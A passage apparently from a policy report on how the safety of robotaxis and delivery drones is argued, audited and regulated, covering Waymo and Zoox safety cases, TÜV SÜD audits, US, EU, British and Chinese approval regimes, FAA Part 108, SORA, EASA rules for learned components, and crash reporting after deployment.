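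As Koopman and Widen explain, UL 4600 leaves each company to define what "safe" means in its own safety case, so two companies could both conform while accepting very different risks. An auditor who confirms conformity should therefore also report the level of risk the company chose.

### Waymo's twelve criteria and Zoox's single estimate

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe how the company builds its argument and call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". For each kind of test, the subclaims are that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it.

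Waymo checks its safety cases with what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers work down from the top claim, asking whether each pass mark makes sense and whether the whole set is sufficient. They also work up from the evidence, asking how rigorous each test was and how much of the problem it covered. For instance, collision-avoidance testing covers only conflicts that other road users start, so the case needs different evidence about conflicts that Waymo's own cars start. Waymo also checks whether staff follow the written processes.

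*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo reviews before approving a release. Some concern predicted performance, such as crash rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic law, and how often cars block the road. Others concern the engineering work, such as whether engineers have completed the hazard analysis and resolved known bugs.

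The specialists responsible for each method report their results to a steering committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with a limit on total mileage, a slower introduction or a narrower set of conditions. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment.

The paper appeared in May 2025, before the school-bus violations and the San Francisco power cut, and its criteria cover both kinds of failure. It does not give Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars met a target that was too weak or Waymo had never tested these situations properly.

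Zoox adds the predicted risks from driving software, the vehicle and fleet operations into one estimate, expressed as miles per collision, injury or death. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), every safety-relevant software release has to pass this check. Waymo's researchers think a fully quantitative total like this is unachievable at present.

Zoox's sum is easier to challenge because critics can dispute individual numbers. But the total leaves out any hazard Zoox has overlooked, and an acceptable total can still hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox says 3 million miles of driving give it "quite a high confidence" in its prediction. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, so the mileage allows a rough check on injuries. At the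 average American rate, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.04, so Zoox's prediction about deaths still rests almost entirely on analysis.

### What TÜV SÜD examined

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety-case programme and, separately, its remote assistance. For the safety case, auditors reviewed the policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that Waymo applied those policies consistently. Waymo reported that the programme followed all the guidance in a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

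The announcement describes an audit of how Waymo manages its safety case. It does not say that TÜV SÜD repeated any tests or judged the cars safe enough. It also omits the safety case itself, the numerical targets, the number of claims the auditors checked and any weaknesses they found. A company can follow a good process and still release faulty software, and Waymo was distributing its school-bus fix in the same month.

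The guidance used in the audit, AVSC (2025), also came from the industry. It helps assessors judge whether evidence supports the claims in a safety case. Companies in the consortium wrote it, and AutoVision News listed Waymo among the core members in 2023. Industry experts know the technology best, so their involvement is reasonable, but it means the audit did not test Waymo against a standard set by outsiders. The final guidance is dated 14 October 2025 and the audits took several months, so some of the work probably began before the guidance was published.

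### Sampling a case with hundreds of claims

Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, says its safety case has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. No outside reviewer could check it all thoroughly in a few weeks. In early 2026 Aurora hired Edge Case, the company behind Wagner and Carlan's framework, to evaluate the case. According to Business Wire, Edge Case reviewed the overall structure and a sample of the claims.

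Assessors who check a random sample of the claims in a safety case can detect widespread weakness but easily miss a single bad claim. Suppose 25 of 500 claims have poor evidence. A random sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only one claim is bad, perhaps the claim that the vehicle stops for school buses, the chance falls to 10%. Assessors should therefore examine every claim whose failure could kill someone and sample only the rest.

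*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a three-stage method that Wagner has used on several developers' safety cases. Assessors compare the argument with cases that experts have already reviewed, then judge the quality of the evidence. Repeating this during development lets engineers fix gaps before launch. The comparison makes omissions easier to find, but the reference cases include Edge Case's own framework, so both the developer and the assessor could miss a hazard that the framework omits.

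*Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo, describes a similar approach that starts from individual claims and their evidence. Such methods should make assessments more consistent. They would be more convincing if two teams assessed the same case separately and published how often they disagreed.

### Cars that take spoken or written instructions

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and ordinary-language instructions into driving actions, create a hazard that older safety-case patterns do not cover. The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the car's surroundings. For example, obeying "reverse" may be harmless in an empty car park but could kill a child standing behind the car.

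*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable argument patterns. One supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. The second claim is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless. Engineers split each claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, and look for evidence for each situation. They also extend the usual hazard analysis to list the expected results of safe instructions.

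Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research system that uses a camera to drive in the CARLA simulator. Their safety case is a useful outline, but it is not evidence that SimLingo is safe on a real road. An assessor would need both error rates, measured separately in each situation. If passengers gave a million instructions, 1,000 of them dangerous, a system that rejected 99% of the dangerous ones would still carry out ten of them. The researchers leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later work.

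A developer may also depend on a language model that another company controls. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier can change such a model and the system's owner has no control over the update. A car company could avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the model and repeating its tests before accepting a new version.

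### Bias, confidence and secrecy

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that this encourages confirmation bias, because authors look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. To counter this, Waymo adds columns for limitations and counterarguments to the tables in its safety case. It also assigns the writing to people who did not develop the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias.

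These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The counterargument column also records why Waymo rejected alternatives, which is easier than trying to refute the main claim. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim, and they invited outside experts to workshops to find defeaters. A developer could also reward reviewers for each serious defeater they find.

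Most safety cases also lack a number for overall confidence. In the small robotaxi case, 95% confidence in each of the five subclaims would guarantee only 75% confidence that all five are true. With 300 independent claims at 99% each, the chance that all are true would be about 5%. That calculation is too pessimistic for a real case, because several claims may support the same conclusion and some errors would matter little. Even so, hundreds of individually convincing claims may not make a convincing case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe methods for calculating confidence as a research topic, and often accept a judgement that the remaining doubts are insignificant. Conservative Bayesian inference can help when a claim concerns a failure rate, but it can't determine whether a list of hazards is complete.

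Payment creates another conflict of interest. Aurora hired its assessor, and Waymo presumably paid TÜV SÜD. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The usual defence is that audits need money and close access to the company, and that auditors known for approving bad work would lose business. This defence is much weaker when findings stay private, because outsiders have little on which to judge the auditor. A regulator could choose the auditor while the company paid, and the auditor could publish its scope, sampling method and unresolved objections.

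Waymo told journalists in 2023 that companies typically share complete safety cases with regulators because they contain sensitive business information, according to The Verge Today. This sensitivity justifies withholding source code or details that would help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason to withhold pass marks and known limitations. Aurora published the top four levels of its claims in 2021, and Edge Case has published nine levels of its template. These upper levels are the easiest to publish and the least informative, because the evidence supports the detailed claims at the bottom.

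### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weak. They became prominent in industries where disasters had exposed poor management of known dangers. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The government also changed the regulator and other safety rules at about the same time, so a later fall in accidents could not show how much the safety cases contributed.

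A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed important dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems had prepared the case, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The accident shows that a written argument and an outside reviewer can both fail, though one accident does not show that safety cases do more harm than good.

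Research such as *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) examines how practitioners view safety cases, not whether safety cases prevent accidents. Engineers may find a safety case useful for organising their work even if it doesn't prevent any accidents.

It would be difficult to test fairly whether safety cases improve safety, because companies that write them carefully probably take more care in other ways too. Recalls offer a more practical test. After each one, an independent reviewer could check whether the company's safety case had already included the claim that failed, what evidence supported it, and whether anyone had raised the relevant defeater (a reason to doubt the claim). If the claim was often missing, companies would need better ways of finding hazards.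 If it was often present but poorly supported, safety cases would need stricter assessment.

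## What regulators require before deployment

Waymo's safety board approves each release of the company's software. Countries, and states within the United States, differ on whether a company must also convince someone outside it before its vehicles go into service. Some regulators accept a developer's declaration that it meets the rules. Others set tests, or examine the developer's safety argument and can refuse permission.

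### American self-certification

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell them without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA buys and tests some models later and can force a recall. The standards cover brakes, lamps, airbags and much else, but none covers how well software drives. A company can therefore turn an ordinary car into a robotaxi and, if it keeps the steering wheel and pedals, meet every federal standard without NHTSA checking whether the car detects pedestrians.

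Vehicles built without manual controls get more scrutiny because some standards assume a human driver. Standard 102, for instance, requires a display showing which gear the transmission is in, which is useless without a human driver. The manufacturer has to apply for an exemption and show, for example, that the vehicle is as safe overall as one that complies. Each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2026 NHTSA granted the first exemption for the commercial use of purpose-built robotaxis without features such as steering wheels, according to Mondaq (2026). The same driving software could therefore go through federal review in one vehicle but not in another.

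NHTSA is now removing many of these obstacles. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the gear display requirement for vehicles without manual controls, and in June the agency proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency wants to keep the performance requirements and remove those that dictate design. This is reasonable, since a brake pedal doesn't make a robotaxi safer if nobody will use it. But NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, and manufacturers that no longer need one won't have to accept them.

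### California's permits and Texas's signed statement

States control licensing, registration and traffic law. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission must also approve paid rides. In April 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring a safety case and, for cars, at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage.

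The required 50,000 miles are too few to estimate crash rates reliably. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without one. The requirement is more useful for giving engineers time to find common faults and the department a record to ask questions about.

Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. A company gets it mainly by attesting that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin for weeks before Waymo found the cause. A company unaware of such a fault could attest in good faith, so the requirement protects people only from faults the company already knows about.

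The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published on 3 September 2026, doesn't change this division of powers and creates no binding obligations. Mondaq notes that a traffic violation under state law can also be evidence of a safety defect under federal law. The department expects automated vehicles to work on existing roads without special roadside equipment, so developers can't make safety depend on messages from infrastructure that may never be built.

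### The planned federal driving test

NHTSA has considered regulating driving software for years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discussed options ranging from mandatory disclosure to new binding standards. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed federal evaluation and oversight for companies that volunteer.

NHTSA's current plan, listed in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99, could lead to a binding standard. The agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated driving system must be able to do, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The tests would reflect how a company intends to use its vehicles and where the system would be the sole driver. NHTSA also plans metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. The law firm Sidley describes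 the plan as more ambitious and longer-term than the changes to existing standards.

NHTSA's rulemaking is still at an early stage. In September the agency was preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before it drafts a rule. It also scheduled a workshop on automated driving regulation for 1 and 2 December, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

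Morrison wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. American law also requires federal vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms, because manufacturers certify themselves. Lamps are easy to specify this way, and in October NHTSA proposed fixing the colour, brightness and position of the cyan lamps that manufacturers may fit to identify automated vehicles. It is much harder to specify when a car should expect a pedestrian to cross.

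Suppose one competency is stopping for a school bus. A tester parks a bus with its stop arm out, sends the car towards it at 25 mph, and requires the car to stop and stay still until the arm retracts. If the car passes 30 times out of 30, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 10% of the time in those conditions. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Such a test would catch a car that can't recognise a school bus at all.

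A test on an empty track might have missed Waymo's fault, because the software might never have classified the stopped car as blocking the bus. Varying the position of the bus and other traffic would help, but each variation must be repeatable so that two laboratories get the same result. If NHTSA publishes every detail in advance, developers can tune their software to the test. The agency could compromise by publishing the range of conditions and the pass mark, then drawing the individual tests at random.

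Pending bills in Congress, including the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to have a safety case. If a company only had to keep the document and produce it on request, it would still judge its own evidence before launch, though NHTSA could check the document after a crash. If NHTSA had to accept the case before launch, the United States would be moving towards the European system.

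### UN rules and European type approval

Most of Europe uses type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. The United Nations hosts the negotiations on many of the technical rules. Its rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, covers Level 3 systems on motorway-type roads. A broader regulation on automated driving systems, which negotiators finished drafting in early 2026, also covers vehicles without a driver.

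Under the draft, the manufacturer needs a safety management system (organised processes for finding and controlling hazards) and a safety case for the vehicle. Assessors audit both, then check the claims with tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service. An assessor could therefore examine how the company looks for conflicts between software features, as well as watching the car stop for a school bus.

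Negotiators wrote the requirements in two versions. One is for countries that use type approval, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU, and lets them recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. NHTSA would still have to put it into American law, which requires objective standards that are hard to reconcile with a safety case.

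In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer submits its safety analysis to a national approval authority, which usually relies on a designated technical service, such as TÜV SÜD, to do the assessment. The assessors audit the company's safety management, check whether its simulations are credible, and run their own tests. The original rules limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. National or local authorities decide where the vehicles may operate.

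The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the rate for human drivers in the United States. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this rate would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so the assessors have to decide whether analysis, simulation and tests together make it believable that the vehicle meets the target. The target is still useful because the manufacturer has to explain how its evidence relates to it.

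The technical service is more independent than an auditor whose findings stay private, because a public authority designates it and makes the final decision. But the manufacturer normally pays for the work and can often choose among several services, so some conflict of interest remains.

### Britain's careful driver and China's trials

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to authorise. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a service with no one in charge aboard also needs a licensed operator. The government planned to allow early passenger services under a separate permit scheme from 2026 and to implement the Act fully in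 the second half of 2027.

The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading safety information, or in certain circumstances to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The regulator depends on the company for most of its evidence, so this rule may matter as much as the wording of the safety standard, though it doesn't help when the company is honestly mistaken.

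China relies heavily on staged trials. Under a national pilot programme that began in 2023, a manufacturer applies together with the company that will use the vehicles. Ministries and their experts review the plan, testing organisations examine the product, and the vehicles then operate on a limited set of roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 models for specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. City governments license robotaxi services and often require a company to progress in stages from having a safety driver at the wheel to having no staff in the car.

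Staged trials produce evidence from the streets where the cars will operate, and officials can stop expansion if a problem appears. The trials also expose the public to a system whose rare failures nobody has measured yet. A city that wants to attract robotaxi companies may be reluctant to hold them back, and outsiders can't check its decision unless it publishes the trial results.

| Regime | Main evidence before launch | Who judges it |
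|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Compliance with standards that do not cover driving ability | The manufacturer |
| California | Test record and permit application | Two state agencies |
| Texas | Signed statement | The company, with state authorisation |
| European Union | Safety analysis, audit, track and road tests | National authority and technical service |
| Great Britain, once fully in force | Evidence against the careful-driver standard | The government |
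| China | Product tests and staged trials | National ministries and city governments |

### From drone waivers to declared compliance

American drone companies face more federal scrutiny before launch than robotaxi companies do. They need a waiver or exemption for most flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and the FAA assesses the safety case for each. In April 2026, the agency set out how it would use a newer power to waive any of its regulations for drones. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), applicants no longer have to show a public benefit under this route, but they must still show that their flights would not reduce safety or would be as safe as flights under the normal rule.

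Some delivery drones have also gone through type certification, in which the FAA approves the design. The agency treated one such drone as a special class of aircraft with its own airworthiness criteria (FAA, 2022). These criteria rely largely on demonstration. The manufacturer must fly the drone for a set number of hours without any failure that causes a loss of control or takes it outside its planned area.

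Case-by-case review lets the FAA look closely at unusual operations, but it scales poorly. A pipeline company may need 20 separate waivers for its inspections, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The proposed Part 108 would replace most of them with two kinds of approval.

Under the FAA's proposal, a permit would cover operations the agency considers lower risk. A delivery company could use up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds including its load, over areas in the three least dense of five population categories. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that heavier drones, larger fleets or denser areas would require a certificate. To get one, a company would need a safety management system, a training programme, validation tests, and assessments of its radio communications and the risk to people on the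 ground. In the densest category, which includes the centres of large cities, its drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

The fleet limit is a weak guide to total risk because it doesn't limit the number of flights. If each of 100 drones made 30 deliveries a day, the company would make about 1.1 million a year. At one crash per 100,000 flights, it would have about 11 crashes a year under the lower-risk permit. The FAA would approve each flying area and ask for the approximate number of daily flights, so it could take the number of flights into account.

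Part 108's largest change would be to how aircraft are approved. Standards bodies would write technical requirements and tests, and the FAA would decide whether to accept them. The manufacturer would then test its design, submit a declaration of compliance and get "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a type certificate. It would also have to test and inspect each aircraft and give the FAA access to its facilities and data. Under eCFR's *§ 107.160 Declaration of compliance*, the FAA already accepts declarations for some small drones that fly over people, and Part 108 would extend the method to aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds.

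AUVSI, the drone industry's association, supports the change, and its *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* argues that the present mix of waivers and exemptions has limited the industry's growth. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* objects that without clear third-party assessment or consistent benchmarks, operators can't tell whether a declaration is enough to show that an aircraft is safe. It also argues that letting industry standards define compliance could create a conflict of interest.

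The objection is strongest for learned components. A laboratory can measure a propeller's strength in much the same way for every manufacturer, but the result of a perception test depends on which images the tester chooses. A company could honestly declare that its detector met a standard whose test data contained no cranes or wires. For these components, the FAA should at least require an outside laboratory to hold the test data.

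Responsibility for flights would also move from individual pilots to companies. An operations supervisor would have overall responsibility, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Pilot Institute reports that coordinators would need five hours' experience with the drone model and could work no more than 14 hours a day or 50 hours a week. The manufacturer would state in its manual how many drones one coordinator may oversee, and that limit is a safety claim that needs its own evidence. The FAA would also require companies to plan for losing contact with a drone and to show that radio coverage is adequate before flying in an area.

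The limits and duties described here come from a proposed FAA rule that was not in force at the start of December 2026, and the final version may differ. The FAA missed a September 2024 deadline for the proposal and published it in August 2025. According to DLA Piper, an executive order implied a final rule by April 2026, but the FAA missed that date too. AVweb (2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under White House review, four days before the deadline set by Congress.

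### A suburban delivery drone under SORA

European authorities assess many drone operations with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 1.8 metres across, flies at up to 30 m/s and stays below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace. The steps below follow version 2.5 of the method.

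The company first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. This drone is in the category for aircraft up to 3 metres across with speeds up to 35 m/s. It will fly over areas with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, so its initial class is 6. Each one-point increase in class represents roughly a tenfold increase in expected deaths per crash.

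The company can lower the class by reducing the harm a crash would do. It claims a one-point reduction because most people in the suburb are indoors, where a roof would protect them from a small drone, and another for a parachute, which brings the final ground risk class to 4. For each point, the company has to show that the measure cuts the risk by about 90%. The indoor claim would be doubtful for a route that passes a school playground at lunchtime.

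The next step is to assess air risk, which is graded from class a to class d. Low flight over a built-up area in uncontrolled airspace starts in class c, because helicopters may be nearby. The company therefore needs a detect-and-avoid system with a risk ratio of 0.33 or less.

Ground class 4 and air class c together give an assurance level (SAIL) of IV on a scale from I to VI. The level determines how strong the evidence must be for each of 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as the drone's design, maintenance, crew training and response to bad weather. For some objectives, the company's own declaration is enough. Others need supporting evidence such as test results, and the most demanding need a check by a competent third party. At SAIL IV, EASA normally examines the design as well, while the national aviation authority decides whether to authorise the operation.

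SAIL IV corresponds to losing control of the drone no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, 30,000 hours without a loss of control would support that rate. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, could complete those hours in 60 days, but they would have to fly somewhere less risky than the suburb.

Suppose the company shows that crewed aircraft rarely fly low over this suburb, and the authority agrees to reduce the air risk to class b. The assurance level falls to III, and the corresponding loss-of-control rate rises to one in 1,000 hours, which 3,000 hours of test flying would support. The acceptable risk ratio for detect and avoid also rises, to 0.66. Because the lower air risk class reduces the test flying needed by 90%, the authority should examine the traffic data carefully, especially if they come only from ADS-B.

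SORA is good at matching the evidence it requires to the danger, and it makes the company's assumptions visible. It is much less useful for learned components. An authority can use it to decide that a detector needs strong assurance, but needs another method to judge whether the training data were good enough.

### EASA's rules for learned components

EASA proposed such a method in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The agency wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and hopes the same framework can eventually apply to all of aviation.

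Engineers normally trace written requirements to individual pieces of code, but EASA (2026) notes that this may not be fully possible for a learned component. EASA therefore wants "learning assurance", which is evidence about each step that produced the component.

The learning assurance steps in an earlier EASA concept paper resemble those of AMLAS, from managing the data to verifying the network again on the target computer. For a drone's wire detector, the developer would have to show that the images represent the places and weather where the drone will fly, that the labels are right, and that the detector copes with small disturbances. The developer would also have to control which version is in use and monitor its performance after approval. Like AMLAS, learning assurance does not set a pass mark, which has to come from the aircraft's safety assessment.

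The proposal covers two levels of AI, as Unmanned Airspace also reports. At Level 1, the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot. At Level 2, it works with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight. The proposal does not cover Level 3, which is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time.

That exclusion matters for delivery drones. If one remote pilot oversees 32 aircraft and a learned system steers one of them away from a helicopter, the pilot may have no time to approve the manoeuvre or even notice it. Classifying this as Level 2 because a pilot is nominally supervising would leave the hardest questions unanswered. EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

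In June 2026 EASA published a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, which covers Level 3, reinforcement learning, and operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is guidance to prepare for future rules, so a drone company can use it to plan its evidence but can't get an approval just by following it.

EASA had also planned a second formal proposal for 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that it would connect the general framework to the existing rules for aircraft, drones and other parts of aviation. EASA's list of its recent AI work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, does not include this second proposal, and it does not appear to have been published by early December. Until EASA makes that connection, the November 2025 proposal describes what good evidence would look like but does not specify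 which drones need it.

### Tests, safety cases or declarations

Prescribed tests treat every company alike, and their results are hard to dispute. A new company knows what it has to achieve, and the public can compare results. The tests work best for abilities that every vehicle needs and that testers can check under repeatable conditions, such as stopping for a mannequin or responding to a blocked camera. They work badly for unusual designs and rare combinations of events, and a developer may stop improving its vehicle once it passes.

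Safety-case approval can deal with those problems because companies can tailor the evidence to the design and the place where it will operate. The regulator can ask a robotaxi company in San Francisco about power cuts and one in Atlanta about school buses. But the regulator needs staff who can find the weak points in an argument that the company has spent years preparing. Without such staff, the review may delay deployment by months and do little to improve safety.

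Delaying deployment leads to more crashes if the new vehicles are safer than human drivers. Over 271 million miles, Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark. For an equally safe fleet that would replace a million miles of human driving a week, a six-month delay would mean about five more serious crashes. This is a fair argument for quick decisions but not for skipping review, because it assumes the new fleet is as safe as Waymo's, which is what the regulator is trying to establish.

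Declarations are the quickest method, and they put responsibility on the company that knows the system best. They are reasonable when a failure would do little harm, or when the regulator can easily check the claim later and punish a false one. A declaration that a drone weighs less than 55 pounds meets both conditions, but the regulator can't easily check a declaration that its software will recognise every person in a garden, and a failure could seriously injure someone.

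Ideally, regulators would use all three methods, choosing among them according to the harm a failure could cause, much as SORA does. For robotaxis, this would mean declarations for simple equipment, independent tests for basic driving skills, and outside approval of the safety case before a company removes the driver. American federal rules currently rely on declarations for the vehicle and require neither independent driving tests nor outside approval of the safety case.

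## Oversight after deployment

A regulator's approval, or a manufacturer's own certification, covers a vehicle as it was on one date. Its software, its support staff and the roads it uses change after that, so somebody has to notice if it becomes less safe and stop it from operating if necessary.

### One fault from first incident to repair

A hypothetical robotaxi company has 3,000 cars that drive 4 million miles a week, about the size of Waymo's operation in February 2026. On 1 March it installs an update that makes the cars sometimes drive past a road worker holding up a stop sign. This happens 20 times a week across the fleet, and in one of every 50 cases the car hits someone.

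No federal rule requires the company to report each time a car ignores a stop sign without causing harm. NHTSA relies mainly on its Standing General Order, which covers crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five calendar days to report a serious crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash is serious if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or any vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. At the assumed rates, the first such crash would come after two and a half weeks on average, by which time the cars would have ignored about 50 stop signs.

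The five-day reporting period starts when the company has "notice", which can come from an unverified allegation in a news story or lawsuit, so the company cannot wait to finish its own inquiry before reporting. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

After a crash, NHTSA's investigators can open a preliminary evaluation, demand logs of similar events, and move to a deeper engineering analysis. They can also open an investigation without a crash. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) describes a petition that cites three social media videos. NHTSA has 120 days to decide whether to investigate.

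Once the company decides that the fault is a safety defect, it has five working days to file a recall report, whether or not anyone has been hurt. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. The company can install new software in all its cars within days, but it still has to check that the software works. If the cars passed 20 workers a week before the repair, one week with no passes would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 85%. Eight such weeks would show, with the same confidence, a fall of at least 98%. The company must search its recordings for passes, because some may not lead to complaints. NHTSA can open a recall query if it doubts a repair, as it did over Waymo's school-bus fix about a year after the fix reached every car.

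### Counting crashes without counting miles

The June 2025 amendment ended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). Two companies no longer both have to report the same crash unless they have different information, which should reduce the duplicates that Teoh and colleagues had to remove by hand. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the time spent on paperwork falls from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

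The amendment also set a threshold for minor crashes. A company must report these monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something else. NHTSA wanted to filter out reports of another vehicle bumping a stationary robotaxi, because they rarely help its investigators. This is sensible when the robotaxi is waiting at a red light, but the threshold may also exclude crashes in which a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind taps its bumper. Crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

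The order has never required companies to report how far their cars drive, and fleet size is a poor substitute. A company with 1,000 robotaxis might report 50 crashes in a year that were serious enough for a human driver to have called the police. If each car averages 100 miles a day, the crash rate is 1.4 per million miles, well below the 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. At 30 miles a day, it is 4.6, above the human rate. Tesla does not disclose even the size of its robotaxi fleet, so NHTSA had to estimate it at about 1,000 cars.

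Several organisations asked NHTSA to widen the order. The agency replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that investigators can ask for mileage later. This is a weak reason for leaving mileage out. Early warning also requires a crash rate, since twice as many crashes may mean a defect or twice as many cars. NHTSA allows two hours for each crash report, and a monthly mileage total for each city would add little work. Teoh and colleagues want such totals, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately. They also want each crash report to identify who or what was driving at the moment of impact, because the current data do not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance.

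The order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. That would be a natural time to add mileage to the data companies must report.

### How a company watches its own fleet

A company can count warning signs long before it has enough injury data to analyse. These leading indicators include hard braking, near-collisions, traffic violations, unplanned stops and requests for remote help. An indicator is useful only if it tends to rise before harm does. Companies can also misread indicators. Motional, a robotaxi developer, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote-assistance sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the software has improved at passing obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

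Companies should set limits for suspending service in advance, before the decision affects their revenue. For frequent events, the limit can be statistical. If a fleet averages 40 near-collisions a week, the count will typically vary by about six through chance alone, so a week with 60 justifies suspending service to find the cause. For an event that could kill someone, a single occurrence may be enough to justify suspension. The scope of the suspension should match the likely cause, from one street for an unmapped road closure to the whole fleet for a fault in shared software.

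Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service, according to a collection of company letters to Senator Edward Markey that opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Similar measures could have shortened the queue of cars waiting for remote staff to respond during San Francisco's power cut.

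### Releasing updates in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few cars first. If the update in the road-worker example had gone to 5% of the fleet, those cars would have ignored about one stop sign a week instead of 20. After three weeks, they would have ignored about three signs instead of 60, and the company would have had a 95% chance of having at least one case to find.

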